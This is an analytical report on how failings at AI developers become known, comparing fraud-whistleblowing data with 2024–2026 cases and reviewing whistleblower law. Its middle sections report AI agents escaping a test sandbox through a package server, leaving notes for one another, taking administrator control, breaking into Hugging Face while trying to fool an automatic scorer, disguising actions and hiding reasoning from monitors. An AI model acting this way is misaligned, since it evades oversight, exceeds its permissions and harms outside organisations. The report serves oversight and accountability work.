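If each of *n* witnesses decides independently and reports with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, the chance is 14% for three witnesses, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. If people behaved this way, a large company would find it very hard to keep a secret.

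But witnesses often share the same reasons for silence. Suppose that half the time nobody sees the conduct as a breach, so nobody reports it, and the rest of the time each witness has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of twenty witnesses reports then falls from 64% to 32%, and adding more witnesses could never raise it above 50%.

Part of that drop occurs because the average witness's chance of reporting falls from 5% to 2.5%. To separate the two effects, the last column of the table raises the chance of reporting to 10% whenever people do see a breach, which returns the average to 5%.

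| Witnesses | Independent, 5% each | Half the time nobody sees a breach; otherwise 5% each | Half the time nobody sees a breach; otherwise 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% | 50% |

Whether witnesses' silence is correlated makes little difference to the chance of a tip when there are three witnesses, but a large difference when there are twenty. If their silence is correlated, adding thirty more witnesses to those twenty raises the chance very little. A company or regulator would gain more by making breaches easier to recognize.

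The 5% is illustrative, and the fraud data suggest it is too high. If twenty people knew of a typical fraud and decided independently, each would need only about a 1 in 400 chance of exposing it for employees to expose one fraud in twenty. Either individual employees very rarely go outside the company or their silence is strongly correlated, and probably both are true.

When people involved in AI testing stay silent together, the most likely cause is a shared belief. Engineers on one team learn the same methods from the same people, so they tend to accept the same weak test, and twenty of them are little more likely than one to report it. A company lawyer who tells everyone that a release is only a minor update could have the same effect.

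Loyalty can also affect everyone at once. Employees who hold shares all stand to lose money if a scandal breaks before a share sale. Colleagues who believe their company is more careful than its competitors may all think a report would help those less careful competitors. If the company dismissed the last person who complained, everyone has probably heard about it.

The effect of complicity on reporting is harder to predict. People who helped with a breach have a shared interest in hiding it, but they may also want to report it before someone else does. Of the employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 35% seem to have come forward partly to avoid legal liability.

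Witnesses may also wait for someone else to act. Suppose each would benefit from seeing the breach exposed, but whoever reports it would suffer harm nine tenths as large as that benefit. A witness will then report only if the chance that everyone else stays silent is at least 90%. In equilibrium, each of three witnesses reports with a probability of about 5%, and the chance of at least one report is about 15%. With twenty witnesses, each reports with a probability of about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. In this simple model, extra witnesses make a report *less* likely because each relies more on the others. Real people differ in courage and in how much they care, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. A reward that goes only to the first person to report would counteract it.

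### From fraud to AI testing

Fraud victims can notice that money is missing, and customers and vendors sent almost a third of the tips in ACFE's survey. But people harmed by the misuse of a poorly tested model may never learn that a better test would have revealed the danger.

Fraud also affects accounts that have to balance, so an investigator can look for it by comparing the books with the bank statements. A safety test report has no similar check unless someone outside the testing team compares it with the computing records.

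Many of the people who expose fraud mainly follow companies' finances, so they would have nothing to examine if wrongdoing left no financial trail. In the whistleblower study, auditors, analysts, short sellers, shareholders, law firms and the SEC, who all work mainly this way, exposed 79 of the 152 frauds that came to light without management. Excluding those cases leaves 73 and raises employees' share of detections from 17% to 36%, even though employees exposed the same number of frauds. If employees turn out to expose most of the known failures in AI testing, the reason could be that hardly anyone else is looking.

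Fraud and deficient testing also differ in concealment. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no attempt to hide the fraud, and the most common method was to create false paper documents, which colleagues can notice and investigators can find. A company can run a weak test or test the wrong checkpoint without forging anything, so fraud data probably overstate how often insiders would report those failures. Fraud is a better comparison for falsified results and for skipped tests that the company claims to have run.

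Insiders' advantage in information is the finding that carries over best to AI testing. Dyck and colleagues found that people without direct access to a company's private information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. The gap may be larger in AI testing, where outsiders have less information. The effect of rewards in health care might also carry over, although those rewards come from money that the government had paid out and could recover. A false statement about a safety test usually involves no such payment.

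The speed of a tip matters more for AI safety testing than for most fraud. A tip that arrives after two years, the typical life of a financial statement fraud, may still help recover money or punish those responsible. By then an AI developer could have released several newer models, and the tip could not undo any harm the untested model had made possible.

Regulators could use the Andersen study's approach to estimate a detection rate for AI testing. Outside evaluators could rerun one developer's assessments and examine its records closely, and regulators could compare the number of problems found with the number that had come to light at developers under ordinary scrutiny. The estimate would be very rough because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while the economists had 2,757 companies to compare.

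## How failings at AI developers have come to light since 2024

Dyck and colleagues sorted 216 suspected frauds. The public record on AI developers since 2024 contains about a dozen comparable cases, too few for reliable percentages but enough to see who tends to expose failings first. Employees who talked to journalists or published their own accounts were the first to expose five of the twelve cases below. The companies disclosed four themselves, and a victim, a watchdog group and a team of outside investigators exposed one each. As far as the public knows, none of the twelve began with a tip.

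Only three of the cases concern deficient testing. In six others, AI agents did something their developer had not authorized, often during a test. The remaining three are general warnings about how the companies treat safety.

### What employees have made public

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had come second to new products. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had never given his team the 20% of computing power it had promised. The claim about computing power would be more useful to a regulator than the complaint about priorities, because company records would confirm or refute it. When Leike spoke out, OpenAI still made departing staff sign lifelong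 non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, which may have kept others quiet.

In 2024 and again in 2025, OpenAI employees told newspapers that the company had cut safety tests short before launching new models. These are the most direct public accounts of deficient testing at any developer. Many people witness a shortened test, so it makes sense that this kind of failing reached the press. But the employees were describing rushed tests, and no American AI law yet required a company to describe its tests truthfully, so the employees had no obvious authority to tip off.

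A 2025 article in The Atlantic, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, revealed an older failing. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes the article, OpenAI's directors discovered for themselves that chief executive Sam Altman, whom they were supposed to oversee, had not been open with them on several matters. One was a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. The directors learned this before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

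David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to thezvi, he was the lead writer of the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. His main complaint, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, was that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

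Robinson was in a better position than almost anyone to name a test that OpenAI had skipped or misreported, but he named none in the passages that drew attention. He may not have known of one, or his duty of confidentiality may have stopped him. Or he may have thought a single broken rule was beside the point, since he wrote that the problem lies deeper than particular rules or laws. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, publicly called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", which is unusual support from inside a company. But neither man alleged a breach of law, and an attorney general can do little with a complaint about culture, even a well-founded one.

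Other departing employees have told the public even less. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned when he left in February 2026 that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not say why he was leaving. The count excludes him because he named no failing.

The largest insider account so far appeared on November 24, 2026, when Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...*, the main claims were that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety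 concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

If a model hides its reasoning during an assessment, a low score may be worthless even when the testers did everything they had promised. A company that knew this and published the score without comment might be misleading the public, and its employees would be the ones who knew about the problem.

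The same sources said the companies were considering keeping their strongest models in-house, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026). That would make employees more important for detecting failings, because outsiders would have neither the model nor a transparency report to examine. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

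Anonymous accounts are hard to check. The companies responded to Axios in general terms. OpenAI, for example, said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, but that would require them to give their names.

### An allegation built from published documents

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, along with its safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). CEO Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. For such models, the framework called for special safeguards against the AI deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded from the published documents that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.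 If so, OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer five days after the release. The company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Its tests had found no such autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

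The dispute began over safeguards and shifted to the quality of a test. Outsiders quickly identified the safeguards issue because the framework and the safety report were public, but they could not see how well the substitute tests worked or how OpenAI's staff had understood the framework before the release. If the people who drafted it had written in an email that the safeguards applied to every high-risk model, OpenAI's explanation would look like an excuse; if they had written the opposite, the allegation would mostly fail. An employee with access to those messages could have settled the question, which outside experts could only debate.

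Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, follow it and describe it honestly. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. So even for the most public allegation under the law, outsiders could not tell whether the state was investigating or whether an employee had come forward.

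### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped through Artifactory, an internally hosted package library that OpenAI let them download software from.

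The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 contains most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents leave notes for one another in Artifactory and use a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
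| July 4–6 | Artifactory fails; agents have taken administrator control of it | Security staff, though their leaders do not grasp the importance of the notes |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected | |
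| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI realizes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were escaping their restrictions more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. One team saw the notes in May, the on-call staff saw a probe of the network in June, and the security staff saw a compromised server in July. Nobody connected this evidence, and on July 17 the company was still treating itself as a possible victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

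A tip probably would not have prevented the attack. The team that noticed agents using the internet in May had little reason to call the Attorney General, since nobody had been hurt and developers constantly catch models taking shortcuts to a high score. After the June alert, a state official would have had two weeks to read the tip, understand it and intervene. Complaining to someone at OpenAI with the power to stop the run would have been much faster. A tip could still have helped check the company's account of what its staff had known after the attack.

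Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, without an insider's tip, and reported it to law enforcement. Yet its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. The connection to OpenAI became clear on July 20, when OpenAI's staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face also told them that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Most victims of a badly tested model would not have logs like Hugging Face's to search.

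OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

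Wijk and colleagues changed the explanation as well as the numbers, concluding that the agents mainly sought clues to how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's own report also describes them as searching for solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

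The researchers' remit did not include the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's investigation of the breach, or its plans to prevent another. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their article, although they wrote that, apart from redactions they pointed out, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The account of which employees knew what, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and its employees are the people best able to contradict it.

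### Incidents that followed

More incidents emerged after Hugging Face went public. On July 20 OpenAI said an internal model had spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox. According to Ta Nea, the model then posted its work publicly on GitHub, although it had been instructed to send the results through Slack. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

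Anthropic disclosed another set of incidents in October. Ta Nea reports that Anthropic's models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and found ways around limits on their access to data and tools. Anthropic said the effects were limited and involved no customer data or internal systems.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) report that OpenAI kept an incident involving a German-language wiki quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and oppose self-policing, so they had reason to choose unflattering examples. Still, The News International reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 institutions about rogue agents by early October, which suggests that the publicly identified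 incidents are a small part of the total.

All four company disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement. The breach may have prompted companies to search their records, just as the Enron scandal led new auditors to look harder at Arthur Andersen's former clients. Or models may have only recently become capable of such attacks. Either way, counting the disclosures as independent discoveries gives the companies too much credit.

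### Counting the channels

The list below combines the 2024 and 2025 accounts of shortened tests into one case because both describe the same practice. It leaves out an intrusion into an Australian Medicare website because it is less clear who discovered the intrusion.

| Became public | What was wrong | Who knew first | Who made it public first | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety work at OpenAI came second to products | OpenAI staff | Jan Leike, on resigning | Warning |
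| 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI shortened safety tests before launches | OpenAI staff | Employees, to newspapers | Deficient testing |
| 2025 | Breach of OpenAI's rules for reviewing releases, by 2023 | People at OpenAI, then its directors | Current and former employees, to The Atlantic | Deficient testing |
| February 2026 | OpenAI released a model without safeguards that its framework appeared to require | OpenAI staff | Midas Project, from public documents | Deficient testing, in part |
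| July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face found the break-in | Hugging Face | Incident during a test |
| July 2026 | OpenAI model posted work publicly against instructions | OpenAI | OpenAI | Incident |
| July 2026 | Anthropic models broke into three organizations | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Incident during tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI agents' activity on a German-language wiki | OpenAI | Outside investigators | Incident |
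| September 2026 | OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI | Incident |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's culture left too little room for care | OpenAI staff | David Robinson, on resigning | Warning |
| October 2026 | Anthropic models exploited software flaws and got around access limits | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Incident |
| November 2026 | Unreleased models hid their reasoning from monitors | OpenAI and Anthropic staff | Anonymous sources, to Axios | Warning |

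The labels for deficient testing describe allegations. No court or regulator has publicly confirmed any of the three.

| First to make it public | Deficient testing | Incidents | Warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, to the press or public | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Company's own disclosure | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Victim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside reader of documents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside investigator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
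| Insider, to an authority | 0 known | 0 known | 0 known | 0 known |
| All | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Employees exposed 5 of the 12 cases (42%), almost exactly the share that tips uncovered in ACFE's fraud survey. The match is a coincidence, since ACFE's figure covers reports from customers and vendors as well as staff, most of them made inside the organization, whereas all five AI cases became known through the press or a public statement. Excluding the three general warnings, employees exposed only two of nine cases.

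Channels other than insiders were the first to expose all six incidents, so the premise that no other channel does better than insiders is wrong for incidents. It may hold for deficient testing, where employees were behind two of the three allegations and the outside readers in the third had only published documents to work from. But three unproven allegations are weak evidence.

The zeros in the last row could be wrong because authorities keep tips confidential. If an employee told California about a skipped test last spring, it would not have appeared in any newspaper. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymized yearly summary of employee reports from January 2027, which should give the first official count. It won't include reports made to other authorities or only to a manager.

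Nine of the twelve cases concern only OpenAI, two concern only Anthropic, and one concerns both. None concerns Google, Meta or xAI. Those companies may test more carefully, or their failings may be less likely to come to light because their employees are less willing to talk and they face less outside scrutiny. The twelve cases are not enough to tell which.

### What other channels could have seen

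Embedded evaluators would probably have noticed OpenAI's tests ending early, because they would have been in the building. They could also have asked the Midas Project's question before GPT-5.3-Codex came out and seen the autonomy test results themselves. In the Hugging Face case, they would have needed to look in the right place. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym experiments, far more than a few visitors could follow. The evaluators' best chance might have been talking in May with the team that had already seen the agents' notes.

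Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, alleging that they had mishandled information, which they dispute. One of them had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the breach. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which OpenAI signed in September, commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary, and each company could negotiate what its evaluator may publish.

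METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents, The Decoder reports. They would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people and whether particular training runs had caused the behavior. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial inquiries to get basic facts out sooner.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are best suited to checking allegations like the Midas Project's. An auditor could read the unredacted framework, ask for the messages in which staff discussed its wording, and judge whether OpenAI had complied. An audit might also catch shortened tests, but only if the framework had promised tests of a particular length or depth. The culture that Robinson described would be harder to document in a compliance report, although auditors must assess internal controls.

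Annual audits find failings late. A failing at a random point in the year happens, on average, six months before the next audit, and the report then has to be written and published. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor arriving in December would have been judging a decision about GPT-5.3-Codex after the company had surpassed it. For the Hugging Face breach, an auditor could have found the June 27 decision in the records, but months too late to stop the run.

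Incident reports are faster, but a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI did not recognize its role in the breach until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Even then, California's law may not have required a report, because the attack took place during a test and injured nobody. OpenAI told the public within a day of recognizing its role, well before the state's 15-day deadline. Mandatory reporting would have made more difference in the case of the German-language wiki, where the company stayed silent for weeks, if the law had covered that kind of incident.

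Private lawsuits start later still. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order changing the companies' conduct and cites a series of incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The evidence in its opening pages comes from newspapers, published research and the companies' own statements. In one of those statements, filed with the SEC before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

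A lawsuit like this depends on other channels to reveal something worth suing over. Its advantage is that, if a judge lets the case proceed, the groups may be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They might then learn why the on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, or what OpenAI's staff thought their framework required in February. First the groups will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, as California requires of private plaintiffs under that law. The companies can contest each step, so any answers could take years.

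## What insiders at AI developers risk and what the law protects

Employees of an AI developer could report a deficient test to an authority long before a lawsuit forced them to testify, but none is publicly known to have done so. Someone who reports may lose shares, a job and perhaps a career, and the laws meant to protect insiders don't cover some of the people who know most.

### Shares and secrecy agreements

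Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, which employees earn over several years. While a company is private, staff can usually sell their shares only in sales the company organizes, so the company can punish former employees by excluding them from the next sale, without taking back any shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

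A threat like that can deter an employee from reporting even if the company never carries it out. An employee with $2 million in shares and a 5% chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $100,000. A successful report benefits the public but usually leaves the employee no better off.

Two kinds of agreement can stop people from speaking. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, including criticism based only on public information, while confidentiality agreements forbid revealing non-public information, whether or not it is critical. An employee who tells a regulator that a published score is false might appear to break both.

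In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board and regulators, and to let them go public if other routes failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

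A month later the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint concerned reports of securities violations, but staff who believed they needed permission to talk to the SEC would probably have been just as wary of a state official asking about safety tests.

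In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that such agreements can deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce them. An employee cannot easily tell which clauses are void. Asking the company's lawyers may attract attention, hiring a private lawyer costs money, and the only sure way to find out is to break the agreement and see what happens.

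Employees also have good reason to expect trouble at work. Of the corporate whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues identified by name, 82% reportedly lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa who loses a job also generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the United States.

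### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. The company and the researchers agree on much of what happened but disagree about why.

Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means looking for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason longer and write down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's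 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained within the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

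On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1.

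The researchers said the reasons they heard made no sense. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. According to The Indian Express (2026), he believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations.

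OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked it to nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she said, reported it immediately. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that in an October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they also denied being The Information's source. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

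OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. According to its October 9 statement, a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, it said that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics.

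OpenAI had reasons to be strict about leaks. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a Saudi national weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in one of the company's meeting rooms. Anthropic, which had just promised METR access similar to an employee's, also told its staff not to share model architectures, the kind of secret involved in OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's refusal to give details doesn't show that it has none, since employers usually keep personnel files private and risk a lawsuit if they publish accusations against former staff.

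Some facts also favor the researchers. Korbak's work required him to talk to the people OpenAI suspected, and security-minded people in Silicon Valley commonly use disappearing messages. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. In 2024, for example, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and that the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues describe how, in January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her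 concerns. These earlier disputes make suspicion reasonable, but they have not been publicly settled either.

Outsiders cannot tell what the three told Greenblatt, whether any of it was confidential, or who gave The Information its story. The deleted messages cannot settle whether the researchers leaked anything. Outsiders also do not know whether OpenAI punishes other staff for using Signal, or whether the researchers' complaints influenced the decision to fire them. Both explanations could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee.

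On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees told the people able to fix the problem, but nobody told an authority.

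The dismissals could discourage reports even if OpenAI was entirely right, because the remaining staff do not know which conduct got their colleagues fired. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and few current employees would confirm it publicly. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with external safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and that it needs to show staff that speaking up is safe through actions it would not take unless it meant them.

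OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on November 16, although the researchers had feared it would use the firings to end its work with METR. However, in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening.

Employees find it safer to speak in large groups. Wang and 1,385 others signed the 2026 petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and she estimated that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier laboratories. The petition concerned the pace of AI in general, so signers did not have to accuse their employers or reveal secrets. An employee who reports a particular test is easier to identify, because they may be one of only three people who could have known about it.

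### Who can claim protection

Whether the law protects an insider depends on who they are, what they report, whom they tell and what a court can do if the employer retaliates. California law matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. In 2025 SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2, which apply only to frontier developers.

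The new sections protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and injury caused by losing control of a model. A test engineer would almost certainly qualify. An engineer on the training team might not, even one who knows which checkpoint the company released and so could reveal that it tested the wrong one. Section 1102.5 protects that engineer better because it covers any employee. Neither provision covers independent contractors.

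New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors who work in the employer's business and have no employees. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects employees of frontier developers as it does those of other companies, but it excludes people who are truly independent contractors. Both laws are most useful to people who work in those states, and many staff of Californian companies work elsewhere.

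European Union law protects the widest group of people. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, job applicants, people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and colleagues who help someone report. Each member state enforces these rights through its own law, so a researcher in San Francisco with an American employer would probably struggle to use them.

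### What they can report, and to whom

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a state or federal law or regulation. It offered little help with AI testing until SB 53's ban on misstatements took effect in 2026. An employee who reports a breach of that ban can now also use Section 1102.5.

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. It also protects those who report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody broke a law. This second protection answers part of the complaint in the Right to Warn letter, but an employee who relies on it has to argue that a disaster large enough to meet SB 53's definition is a real possibility. Someone who knows about a false test report is better off reporting it as a violation,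 because that doesn't require estimating how many people might die.

The employee does not have to be right in either case. "Reasonable cause" means that a sensible person with the same information could have reached the same belief. A falsified score easily meets this standard, as does a skipped assessment that the framework had promised. An engineer who only thinks colleagues used too few attempts would have more trouble meeting it, unless the public report described the test as more thorough than it was.

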